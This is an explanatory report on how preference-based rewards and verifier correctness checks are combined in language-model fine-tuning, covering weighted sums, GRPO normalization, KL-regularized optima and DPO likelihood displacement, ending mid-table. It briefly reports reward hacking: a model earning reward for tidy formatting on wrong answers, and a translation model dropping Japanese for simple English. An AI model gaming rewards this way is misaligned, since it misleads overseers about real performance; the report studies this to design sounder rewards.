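# Adding ground-truth correctness terms to preference-based fine-tuning of language models

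## Preference signals, correctness checks and the ways to combine them

After pretraining a language model on text, developers fine-tune it to make it useful as an assistant. In much of this fine-tuning, people, or other models standing in for them, compare responses to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of response they prefer. Some tasks have answers that a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass tests. For these tasks, developers can also reward correctness directly, and they have to decide how much weight to give it relative to the preference signal.

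### One prompt, two responses

A model might give two responses to the prompt "Pencils come in packs of 3 for £2. How much do 12 pencils cost?" Response A restates the problem, numbers its steps and finds that 12 pencils make 4 packs, but then multiplies 4 by 3 instead of by 2 and ends with a neatly boxed £12. Response B gives only the correct answer, £8.

A verifier is a program or model that checks a response against ground truth. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a maths verifier that parses the final answer into a structured form, simplifies it, and returns 1 if the result is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The presentation of the response does not affect the score. For code, the verifier runs unit tests and can return the fraction passed.

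A reward model is trained on preference comparisons to give any response a score. It doesn't use the reference answer, so it may well score an incorrect response A above a correct response B, for example 0.9 to 0.4. Such errors are common in real reward models. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, tested several on the chat portion of RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is better. ArmoRM, a widely used reward model, picked the better response 76.7% of the time in the normal setting. In the hard setting, where the worse response has the more elaborate style, it did so 34.6% of the time, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

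The length bias can also favour shorter answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models correct and incorrect solutions to grade-school maths problems, with the correct ones in a concise and a padded version. An older model did no better than chance when the correct solution was concise but favoured it when it was padded. Several newer models marked correct solutions down for verbosity. Confidence had a more consistent effect: accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer opened with an expression of doubt, and all five models scored a flatly stated wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. A reward model might therefore prefer a correct answer because of its length or tone rather than its correctness.

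### How preferences become a training target

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for turning scores into the odds of a choice. In the notation of Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, lightly simplified, with r for the score, x for the prompt, y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

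The larger the gap between two scores, the higher the predicted probability that people will choose the higher-scoring response. If response A scores 0.9 and response B scores 0.4, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 62% of the time. Training minimises −log σ of the gap over many recorded choices. The formula uses only the gap, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the predictions, and a reward model's score of zero has no meaning by itself.

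An ordinary reward model scores the whole response, while a process reward model scores each step. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write the training goal for the first as the expected value of a single end score R(x, y), and for the second as the expected value of a sum of step scores R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K. In response A, a good process reward model would give the division a high score and the faulty multiplication a low one.

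Tao and colleagues point out that most reward models for mathematical reasoning learn from problems with checkable answers, and that developers can also label steps automatically. The "preference signal" in a maths experiment may therefore be partly a learned estimate of correctness. The reward model can still be confidently wrong about an answer that a direct comparison with the known answer would settle.

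Once a reward model exists, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. Training usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With π for the model in training and π₀ for the starting model, the objective is to maximise

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new distribution over responses has drifted from the old one, and the KL strength β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The optimal distribution π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · e^(r(x, y)/β). If the starting model produces responses A and B equally often, the scores above make A about 2.7 times as likely as B at β = 0.5, and about 148 times as likely at β = 0.1. When the penalty is weak, a modest scoring error can therefore make the model give the wrong response almost every time.

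Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses that solution to skip the separate reward model. It works on the recorded pairs directly, with the loss

L = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺) ) − β log( π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻) ) )

which falls as the model raises the chosen response, relative to where it started, by more than it raises the rejected one. The loss says nothing about responses outside the pairs. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a toy case in which a model minimises it by moving probability to a third response that nobody had compared with anything.

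### How verdicts become a training target

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, puts the verifier's verdict in the place of the reward model's score. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which also works with learned scores. For each prompt the model generates a group of G responses, called rollouts, and GRPO gives rollout i the advantage

A_i = ( r_i − mean of the group's rewards ) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

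The advantage measures how much better a rollout did than its group average, and training reinforces or discourages the rollout in proportion. If one rollout in a group of eight is correct, it gets an advantage of about 2.5 and each of the others gets about −0.35. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from such a group, which is one practical reason to add a second signal that can still differ between rollouts.

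### The weight on correctness

The simplest combination is a sum. Write p for the preference score and c for the verdict:

R = p + λ · c

Here the preference score always has weight 1, and λ is the weight on correctness. Many studies instead split a total weight of 1 between the two signals. In *G3PO*, for example, Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) trained on w · c + (1 − w) · p, with w at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Factoring out (1 − w) leaves p + (w / (1 − w)) · c, so λ = w / (1 − w). The pencil problem shows the effect of each setting.

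| Share w | Weight λ | Response A, wrong (p = 0.9, c = 0) | Response B, right (p = 0.4, c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.90 | 4.40 |

Equal steps in w produce unequal steps in λ. Raising w from 0.5 to 0.8 quadruples λ, and raising w to 0.9 would bring λ to 9.

Dropping the factor (1 − w) is harmless in GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any factor that multiplies every reward in the group. But when training weighs the raw reward against a KL penalty, the two forms match only if β is also divided by (1 − w).

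A value of λ is also hard to interpret without knowing the scales of the two signals. Zeng and colleagues quote the rewards from one reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model: 2 for a fully matching answer, −1.5 for a partial mismatch and −2 for an answer that is missing or that the program cannot parse, plus or minus 1 for format. The gap between the best and worst answer rewards is 4, against 1 for an ordinary verdict, so the same λ would have four times the effect. Reward model scores also vary in range, so λ = 1 can be a heavy weight in one paper and a light one in another.

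### Four places where correctness can enter

Correctness can be a term in the loss. *Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends DPO from pairs to whole groups of rollouts and inserts a verified solution, called an anchor, into the group. A second loss, weighted by λ, trains the model to score the anchor higher than the incorrect responses.

A correctness check can be added to the reward as a separate term. Peng and colleagues added a reward model's score to the results of checks on factual accuracy and on hard constraints such as length, all with weight 1. (Their formula puts λ on the preference score, while this report puts it on the correctness term.) They used the total to choose between responses and to build training pairs for DPO. Pronesti and colleagues used their weighted sums directly as the reward in GRPO.

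A correctness check can determine the ranking of responses or act as a gate on the reward. Pronesti and colleagues' own method uses strict priority, ranking every response judged correct above every response judged incorrect and using the preference score only to order responses with the same verdict. Tao and colleagues get a similar effect by compressing the reward model's scores into a narrow band around each verdict. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a simpler gate. A model had learned to collect reward for tidy formatting while getting the problem wrong, a small case of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure. The fix was to multiply the correctness score c by a term containing the formatting bonus b, instead of adding the two. A tidy wrong answer, with c = 0, receives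 b when the reward is c + b but nothing when it is c · (1 + b).

Developers can also keep the two signals apart, either in time or across the training data. DeepSeek-R1 separated them in time. R1-Zero, a version trained purely on rule-based rewards, mixed languages and wrote poorly, so, as Zeng and colleagues recount, the developers used verifiable rewards in the early stages and supervised and preference-based training in the final ones. Separation across data sends prompts with reference answers to the verifier and open-ended prompts to the reward model. Developers then have to decide how to classify each prompt, and prompts on the same subject can fall into different groups. Tao and colleagues sorted problems from a single maths dataset by whether generated answers passed a rule-based checker, and took 2,000 from each group.

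Only the first two arrangements have a λ to tune. Strict priority has no weight, a band has a width to tune, and a staged recipe has the order and length of its stages. These settings differ in kind from the λ in a weighted sum, so a result about one arrangement may not hold for another.

### Too little weight and too much

Under-use means setting the weight so low that the correctness term barely changes what the model learns. In the first row of the table, for example, response A still ranks higher even though the verdict is right.

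The opposite fault, over-constraint, can refer to at least three different problems, and researchers do not always say which one they mean. Liu and colleagues use the word for a model tied too closely to reference solutions. An anchor is a particular piece of text, so weighting it heavily pulls the model towards its wording and method, even where other methods are equally good. They think this is probably why very large anchor weights slightly lowered accuracy in their tests.

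Tao and colleagues found a different problem, the loss of useful preference information. Their narrowest band gave the best results on problems that the verifier handled well. Wider bands did better on a mixture that included answers the verifier often failed to recognise, because the reward model provided useful information that the narrow band almost eliminated.

Strict priority also carries the verifier's mistakes into the ranking. If a verifier rejects a correct response, that response ranks below everything the verifier accepted, however highly the reward model scored it. Pronesti and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method and note that in a weighted sum, the preference score could partly make up for the error.

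The three problems need different fixes. Gradually reducing the anchor's weight during training lets the model depart further from reference solutions, but it does not fix a faulty checker. A better checker cannot restore a preference signal that the weighting has made too weak to influence training.

### What "stability" refers to

Papers on combined rewards often report that one method trains more stably than another. They may be measuring any of these:

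- the gradient norm, which is the size of each update to the model, including how often it spikes;
- the KL divergence from the starting model;
- entropy, −Σ p log p over the possible next tokens (word fragments), which is high when the model spreads its bets and low when it is nearly certain;
- the spread of final scores when researchers repeat a run with different random seeds;
- collapse, a sudden and lasting fall in accuracy.

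Identifying collapse requires a threshold. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as collapsed when its reward drops below half its value within 50 updates and stays there for at least 10. The runs used verifiable rewards, where a falling reward means falling accuracy. When training includes a learned reward, the score can rise while accuracy falls, so researchers have to track accuracy separately.

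Entropy is harder to interpret because either a rise or a fall can be a bad sign. In YSS and colleagues' runs, a sharp rise in entropy accompanied every collapse, while other researchers worry that entropy will fall too far and the model will explore too little. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) adds that entropy is comparable between models only when their accuracy is similar.

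Keeping the model close to an earlier version doesn't guarantee stable training either. In *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026), an earlier paper from YSS's group, training collapsed even when a tighter limit removed the updates that strayed furthest from the previous version of the model. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) found that the earliest warning often came from a quantity not listed above, the mismatch between the probabilities that the text-generating software and the training software assign to the same text.

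The measures can give conflicting results within a single comparison. Pronesti and colleagues' strict-priority run had a higher median gradient norm than the GRPO run it was compared with (0.27 against 0.22), which on its own would suggest rougher training. But its gradient norm never exceeded twice its median, while the GRPO run's did so on 7% of updates and peaked at almost five times the median. The strict-priority run also finished slightly closer to the starting model, with a KL divergence of 0.016 against 0.018. Their maths results come from a single seed, so the spread between repeated runs, which might have resolved the conflict, is unknown. That spread can be large. On a 500-problem maths test, Liu and colleagues measured a standard deviation across seeds of 1.84 percentage points for one ranking method and 0.28 for another.

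## What the weight does in theory

The pencil example showed which of two responses a weighted reward ranks higher. How often a trained model would give each response also depends on the KL strength β and the starting model. These frequencies can be calculated exactly for an idealised training run that reaches the best possible balance between reward and the KL penalty. GRPO departs from that ideal in ways that change what λ means.

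### The odds formula

For a fixed prompt, let R(y) be the total reward of response y. Training adjusts the probabilities π(y), which sum to 1, to maximise the objective introduced earlier, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier, the usual tool for maximising under a constraint. Add m · (Σ π(y) − 1) to the objective and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

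R(y) − β( log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + 1 ) + m = 0

So log π(y) equals log π₀(y) + R(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every response. Taking exponentials gives the optimum quoted earlier,

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a shorter proof. For any π, the objective equals β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first part doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the one and only maximum. The result is older than language models: *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to work on control theory in the 2000s, which researchers on fine-tuning largely rediscovered.

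Now put in the weighted reward, R = p + λc:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(p(y)/β) · e^(λc(y)/β)

The last factor is e^(λ/β) for every response with a correct verdict and 1 for every other response. Adding up each group gives

odds of a correct response = e^(λ/β) × the odds at λ = 0

Each increase in λ by an amount β therefore multiplies the odds of being correct by about 2.7.

By the same algebra, Z cancels in the ratio of two responses' probabilities, leaving only their starting probabilities and the difference in their rewards (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*). Suppose a wrong response scores 0.3 higher on preference than a correct one, and the starting model produces both equally often. The odds of the wrong response against the correct one are then e^((0.3 − λ)/β).

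| λ | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 7.4 | 22,000 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.00005 |

The two responses are equally likely when λ equals the lead, whatever the value of β. β controls how abruptly the probability shifts from one response to the other as λ passes that point. When the KL penalty is weak, a small change in λ can shift almost all of it. At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a gap of 0.1 in total reward makes one response about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

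If the starting model favours the wrong response, the switch moves. The two draw level at

λ = lead + β · log( π₀(wrong) / π₀(correct) )

With β = 0.1 and a wrong response that starts out ten times as likely as the correct one, λ has to reach 0.53 instead of 0.3. GX-Chen and colleagues tested a version of this formula in a small simulation with two good answers, with rewards of 0.75 and 1, where the better answer started out less likely. They predicted that the trained model's most likely answer would change at β ≈ 0.132, and it changed between 0.15 and 0.10.

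The relative probability of two correct responses depends on the preference score and the starting model, but not on the weight λ, because both responses carry the same factor. As λ grows, the ideal model approaches the one that preference training alone would produce, with the wrong responses removed and the rest scaled up. In this setting, even a very large weight preserves the preference information among correct responses. If a large weight causes that information to be lost in practice, the cause must be something this ideal leaves out, and GRPO's standardization is one candidate.

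Dymetman argues that developers would do better to choose a target share of correct responses than a value of β, and the odds formula allows the same for λ. If a share A of responses is correct at λ = 0, then reaching a share μ takes

λ = β · ( log( μ / (1 − μ) ) + log( (1 − A) / A ) )

At β = 0.1 and a target of 90%, the required λ is 0.44 for A = 10%, 0.22 for A = 50% and 0 for A = 90%. Dymetman's analysis uses only the verifier's verdict, with no preference term, so A is the starting model's own success rate. With a preference term, A is the success rate after training on preference alone, which a biased reward model can greatly reduce. If the starting model is right half the time but the reward model scores every wrong response 0.3 higher than the right ones, preference training would lower A to about 5% and raise the required λ from 0.22 to 0.52. A weight that suits one reward model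 may therefore be much too low for another, even with the same prompts and verifier.

### When a weighted sum puts every correct response first

A weighted sum can give correctness strict priority over preference if λ is large enough. A correct response with preference score p₁ beats a wrong one with score p₂ when p₁ + λ > p₂, or λ > p₂ − p₁. For this to hold for every pair, λ must exceed the highest preference score of any wrong response minus the lowest preference score of any correct one.

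For example, a group might contain two correct responses, with scores 0.3 and 0.5, and two wrong ones, with scores 0.9 and 0.2. The largest lead of a wrong response over a correct one is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. At λ = 0.5, the correct responses total 0.8 and 1.0, so the wrong response at 0.9 still ranks between them. At λ = 0.7, the correct responses total 1.0 and 1.2, and both rank above the wrong ones. The threshold of λ = 0.6 corresponds to a share w of 0.6/1.6 = 0.375.

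The threshold varies from group to group and isn't known in advance. Pronesti and colleagues point out that a guarantee for every possible group requires a weight larger than the full range of the preference score, which means λ > 1 (w > 0.5) for scores between 0 and 1. Of the three weighted sums they trained, only the one with w = 0.8 meets that condition. No fixed λ can meet it for a reward model with unbounded scores.

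Reducing the other rewards when an answer is wrong can lower the weight that correctness needs to rank right answers above wrong ones. Liu and Xie (2026), in *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning*, trained a model to solve maths problems by writing small Python functions. The reward included credit for functions that ran and passed tests, 1.50 for a correct final answer, and 0.75 if the program's output matched the answer the model reported. A wrong answer could still earn most of this reward, so Liu and Xie cut the credit for working functions to a quarter when the final answer was wrong. Under that rule, a wrong answer earns at most 1.45, and a correct one in a valid format earns at least 1.60. Without the rule, a wrong answer could earn 2.80, and the weight on the final answer would have to exceed 2.70 to keep correct answers in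 a valid format ahead. These side rewards are not preference scores, but the same calculation applies to preference scores.

Under the odds formula, a correct response with only a slightly higher total reward than a wrong one is only slightly more likely than the wrong one, and less likely if it started out rarer. Ranking the correct response higher is therefore not enough to make wrong responses rare. That requires λ to exceed the threshold by several times β.

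### What GRPO's standardization changes

Subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation preserves the order of the total rewards, so a weighted sum above the threshold still gives every correct response the higher advantage. The sizes are another matter. These are the advantages in the group of four:

| λ | Correct, 0.3 | Correct, 0.5 | Wrong, 0.9 | Wrong, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
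| 0 | −0.57 | 0.08 | 1.37 | −0.89 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.17 | −1.44 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.92 | −0.13 | −1.35 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 0.88 | −0.80 | −0.93 |

At λ = 0.7 the responses are ranked correctly, but the wrong response with the high score still has a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely. A wrong response gets a negative advantage only when its total is below the group's average. This happens when λ times the pass rate (the share of correct responses in the group) exceeds the response's lead over the average preference score, which in this example requires λ > 0.85. With a pass rate of 1/8, λ must be more than eight times the lead.

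In the bottom row, where λ = 9, the two correct responses have almost the same advantage, and the preference score hardly matters. Their total rewards still differ by 0.2, as at every other weight, but the standard deviation has grown with λ, so the difference is smaller after normalization. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, observe that dividing rewards by a standard deviation σ amounts to using a KL strength of βσ. The effective weight is then λ/σ on correctness and 1/σ on preference, both relative to β. If half of the responses are correct and the preference scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 and no correlation with correctness, going from λ = 1 to λ = 9 raises the effective weight on correctness by 12% and cuts the effective weight on preference to an eighth. Beyond a certain point, a larger λ adds almost nothing to correctness and mainly removes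 the preference signal, which the odds formula alone would not predict.

Since standardization cancels any common factor, only the ratio of the two weights matters. With the verdict as the only reward, there is no ratio left and λ drops out altogether. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out what takes its place. If a share s of responses is correct, the gap between the advantage of a correct response and that of a wrong one is

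1 / √( s(1 − s) )

which is 2 at a pass rate of 50%, 3 at 1/8 and about 10 at 1%. The pass rate sets the effective weight, and it does so separately for each prompt. Mroueh also proves, under mild assumptions, that repeated rounds of this training settle at a success rate above the starting model's.

In a group of two, the response with the higher reward gets a fixed positive advantage and the other gets the same amount below zero, however far apart their rewards are. If a wrong response leads by 0.3 before the correctness term is added, λ = 0.31 and λ = 30 produce the same update.

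Vojnovic and Yun find a similar result at the end of training. At a stationary point, the gradient of GRPO's usual KL penalty matches that of KL(π₀ ‖ π), with the two distributions swapped, so the final model does not have the exponential form derived above. For a question with two possible answers and large groups, the answer with the higher total reward gets a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²). At β = 0.04, the default they cite from a widely used training library, this lower bound is 99.8%, regardless of the size of the reward gap. The odds formula describes GRPO reasonably well only if the penalty is corrected and the division by the standard deviation is removed.

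#### Groups in which every verdict is the same

In a uniform group, every response gets the same λc, so subtracting the mean removes it and leaves only the standardized preference score. Even λ = 1,000 has no effect on a group in which every response is wrong. Standardization still produces a full-size update, even when the preference scores differ only slightly. Four wrong responses with scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 get advantages of −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16, the same as they would with scores of 50, 51, 52 and 53. The model learns to give whichever wrong answer the reward model scores highest, even if the differences are noise.

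How often this happens depends on the difficulty of the prompt. If each response is correct with probability s, independently of the others, then all eight responses in a group are correct or all eight are wrong with probability s⁸ + (1 − s)⁸. This probability is under 1% at s = 0.5, 34% at s = 1/8 and 66% at s = 1/20. On hard prompts, the correctness term may therefore be absent from most updates, and no choice of λ can fix this under-use.

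If a model could only produce wrong answers, the correctness term would also cancel in the ideal optimum, but a preference gap of 0.01 would stay small relative to β. Dividing by the standard deviation inflates the gap. Many implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, but this only helps when the standard deviation is about as small as the constant. Liu and Xie set advantages to zero when the standard deviation falls below 10⁻⁸, which would almost never happen with a noisy reward model.

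#### The signal with the larger spread

In groups with mixed verdicts, both signals affect the advantage, but not in proportion to their weights. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) calculates the correlation between GRPO's advantage and each reward in a sum. For uncorrelated rewards and large groups, this correlation is the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total. Its square is the share of the total's variance that the reward contributes.

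The standard deviation of a 0/1 verdict with pass rate s is √(s(1 − s)), which is at most 0.5 and is 0.33 at a pass rate of 1/8. With λ = 9, the correctness term then has a standard deviation of 2.98 and a variance of 8.9. An unscaled reward model with a standard deviation of 5 has a variance of 25. If the two are uncorrelated, the preference term accounts for 25/33.9, or about 74%, of the variance, although λ = 9 (w = 0.9) appears to weight correctness heavily. An equal split would require λ ≈ 15 at this pass rate, 10 at a pass rate of one half and 50 at 1%. The balance therefore shifts as the model improves, even if λ is fixed.

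Ichihara and colleagues saw this happen with two automatic scores for translation into Japanese, one for accuracy and one for readability. Readability varied more between responses, and GRPO raised it to the detriment of accuracy. One trained model stopped writing Japanese and returned simplified English, which scored 0.99 for readability. Neither score was a ground-truth check, so the case only illustrates the mechanism. No one would have expected this reward hacking from the nominal weights.

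If a reward model tends to favour wrong answers, its score has a negative covariance with the verdict, and the two terms partly cancel in the total. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes how the shared standard deviation can then fall towards zero, so that dividing by it turns noise into large advantages. The danger is greatest near the tipping point of the odds formula. If the reward model scores every wrong response about 0.3 above the correct ones and λ is 0.3, all the totals are nearly equal, and the small remaining differences determine the update.

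### Normalizing each signal separately

One remedy is to standardize each reward within the group before adding them up:

A_i = ( p_i − mean of p ) / sd of p + λ · ( c_i − mean of c ) / sd of c

Ichihara and colleagues proposed the unweighted version as MO-GRPO. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the weighted version and then rescales the result across the whole training batch, so that the advantages don't grow with the number of rewards. The scale of the reward model no longer matters, so a given λ means the same thing from one reward model to another. If the two rewards are uncorrelated, correctness contributes λ²/(1 + λ²) of the variance, which is half at λ = 1 and 90% at λ = 3.

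Liu, Dong and colleagues had another motive, which was to avoid the information lost by adding rewards before normalizing them. Suppose one response in a pair fails two checks and the other passes one of them. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the second response passes both checks, GRPO gives the same advantages, while GDPO gives −1.41 and 1.41. In their tool-use tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over five runs, accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the format was correct 80.7% and 76.3% of the time, respectively.

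The simpler fix of dropping the division by the standard deviation gave 29.3% accuracy, and the model never produced the correct format. The correctness reward in this task ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so differences in correctness may well have outweighed differences in format.

Separate normalization does not guarantee strict priority for correctness. In the group of four, a plain weighted sum with λ = 1 puts both correct responses first. Separate normalization with λ = 1 gives the correct responses 0.30 and 0.95 and the wrong ones 0.51 and −1.75, so the wrong response with the high preference score ranks above a correct one. The preference scores lie close together, so dividing by their small standard deviation widens the gaps between them by more than normalization widens the gap between the verdicts. The threshold for λ in this group rises from 0.6 to about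 1.12. *BalCapRL* (2026), on training models to caption images, makes the more general point that two responses with equal weighted totals can receive different advantages when each reward is normalized separately. This helps distinguish between trade-offs, but it may also change the ranking by total reward.

A large enough λ restores the guarantee that every correct response outscores every incorrect one. In a group of G responses, two standardized preference scores can differ by at most √(2G), while the standardized verdicts for a correct and an incorrect response differ by at least 2, so any λ above √(G/2) is enough. For a group of eight, that means λ > 2. At that weight, correctness supplies at least 80% of the variance in the combined score if the two signals are uncorrelated.

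Liu and Xie give a similar warning about their own reward. Its weights ensure that a correct answer in a valid format has a higher total than any wrong one, but they guarantee nothing about the advantages of individual tokens. Liu and Xie score each function in a response separately and normalize that score across the group. By their formula, a broken helper function in a response with a correct final answer can receive as little as 0.75, while a working one in a response with a wrong answer can receive about 0.96. Training would then reinforce the working function more strongly. This is arguably what a developer wants from step-by-step credit, but it means that the correctness of the final answer does not have strict priority.

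Groups in which every response gets the same verdict also remain a problem, because standardizing sets each verdict to zero but does not shrink the preference term.

Even a well-balanced update may not produce the intended priorities, since some rewards are easier to earn than others. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for correct maths answers and for responses under 4,000 tokens. The model learned to keep its answers short well before it became more accurate. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a competition maths test, by at most slightly more than one percentage point; a clear effect appeared only at 0.25. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

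Applying the same condition to a preference score that is never negative would solve two of the problems above. Every wrong response would get zero from both terms, so correct responses would come first at any positive λ, before and after separate normalization. Groups of only wrong responses would produce no update, so the model could no longer learn from them, though learning from them was one reason for adding a preference score. Pronesti and colleagues and Tao and colleagues tested two other ways of putting correct responses first, rank-based advantages and narrow score bands.

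### What the formulas take for granted

The odds formula describes the optimum, but training may not reach it. Dymetman distinguishes between cases where the model cannot represent the optimal distribution and cases where it can, but gradient steps do not lead there.

In a toy example, the task was to produce three symbols from an alphabet of three, and the verdict was correct if the first matched the last, which is true of 9 of the 27 sequences. The starting model got this right about 35% of the time. The model in training could see only the previous symbol when choosing the next, so it couldn't match the first symbol to the last in general, but it could repeat one symbol three times. With only a verdict in the reward, the outcome depends on λ/β. At a ratio of 5, the model gave 97% of its probability to the three sequences that repeat a single symbol. At a ratio of 10, it gave 97% to just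 one of them. At the ideal optimum, the six correct sequences that don't repeat a single symbol would have kept almost half of the probability. When Dymetman used a model that could represent the optimum, training with a large ratio still collapsed.

This qualifies the earlier result that a large λ leaves the balance among correct responses unchanged. In practice, a large λ favours whatever correct behaviour is easiest to learn, and the model may lose variety and preferred phrasing. Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction supported by the toy model, not as a theorem about language models. It is a reason to expect harm from very high weights, but it does not establish the weight at which harm begins.

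The formula also assumes that the verifier is always right. The factor e^(λ/β) multiplies the odds of every response the verifier accepts, whether or not it is correct. At β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5 the factor is 148, so a correct response that the verifier rejects becomes 148 times less likely than an otherwise equal response that it accepts. A wrong response that the verifier accepts gets the same increase as a correct one, so λ does not help separate them, and which one is favored depends on the preference score.

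*Rate or Fate?* (2026) presents a mathematical model of training with a verifier that makes random errors. Without a KL penalty, wrong responses die out if the verifier accepts correct responses more often than wrong ones, and take over if it accepts wrong ones more often. With a KL penalty of any positive weight β, the result is a stable mixture of correct and wrong responses, although with a bad verifier and a very small β, almost all of the mixture can still be wrong.

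## Experiments that add correct solutions to a preference loss

Early experiments added correctness terms to the loss to try to fix a problem with DPO, which can widen the gap between chosen and rejected responses while making both less likely.

Suppose a model gives a correct solution to the pencil problem with probability 0.30 and a particular wrong solution with the same probability. Training then lowers the correct one to 0.10 and the wrong one to 0.001. At β = 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.49, even though the model now gives the correct solution a third as often. The total probability of all other responses, which don't enter the loss, rises from 40% to about 90%.

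### When the preferred response becomes less likely

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. In their simplest experiments, they trained on one prompt at a time, and the model had to agree or disagree with a statement in a single token. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small language model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 as probability shifted to "Yes". When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell even more, from 0.99 to 0.03, but it shifted to variants such as a lower-case "yes". They call a shift to equally good responses benign and a shift to much worse ones catastrophic.

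They trace the effect to the way the model represents the two responses. Each update pushes the model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. If the two have similar internal representations, the pushes largely cancel, and what remains can favour something else entirely. For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the model's hidden vectors, its internal state at each token, over the chosen response (H⁺) and over the rejected one (H⁻). They then compute

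H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

A higher score means the two responses are more similar, and the chosen one should lose more probability. To test this, the researchers ranked preference pairs by score and trained separately on sets of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. The chosen responses lost more probability in sets with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring sets. The number of edits separating the two responses, which earlier work had proposed as the cause, did not predict the loss.

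Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals, so the model was learning to prefer one refusal over another. Adding a likelihood term, which rewards the model for giving good responses more probability, prevented the fall. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses worked even better.

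Maths solutions seem likely to cause the same problem, because a correct solution and a wrong one can share nearly all of their text. Response A in the pencil example would be correct if one multiplication were changed. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) adds that the consequences are worse in maths because only a few of the possible responses are correct. Probability that leaves a correct solution therefore has few other correct responses to move to.

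### A likelihood term on correct solutions

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, added a likelihood term to DPO for maths and science questions. Llama-2-70B-Chat wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. A program compared each final answer with the known one, and Pang and colleagues paired correct solutions with wrong ones, about ten pairs per problem. They also put the dataset's human-written solution among the correct ones, so that a problem the model always got wrong still had a winner. With λ for the weight that they call α, the loss on each pair is

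L = L_DPO − λ · log π(y⁺) / |y⁺|

where |y⁺| is the length of the correct solution in tokens. They tried weights from 0.25 to 2 and settled on 1. After training, the new model wrote new solutions and the procedure started again.

Accuracy on the GSM8K test rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after one round and to 81.6% after four. Without the likelihood term, accuracy after one round was only 61.8%. Pang and colleagues made the same comparison on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test.

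| One round of training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
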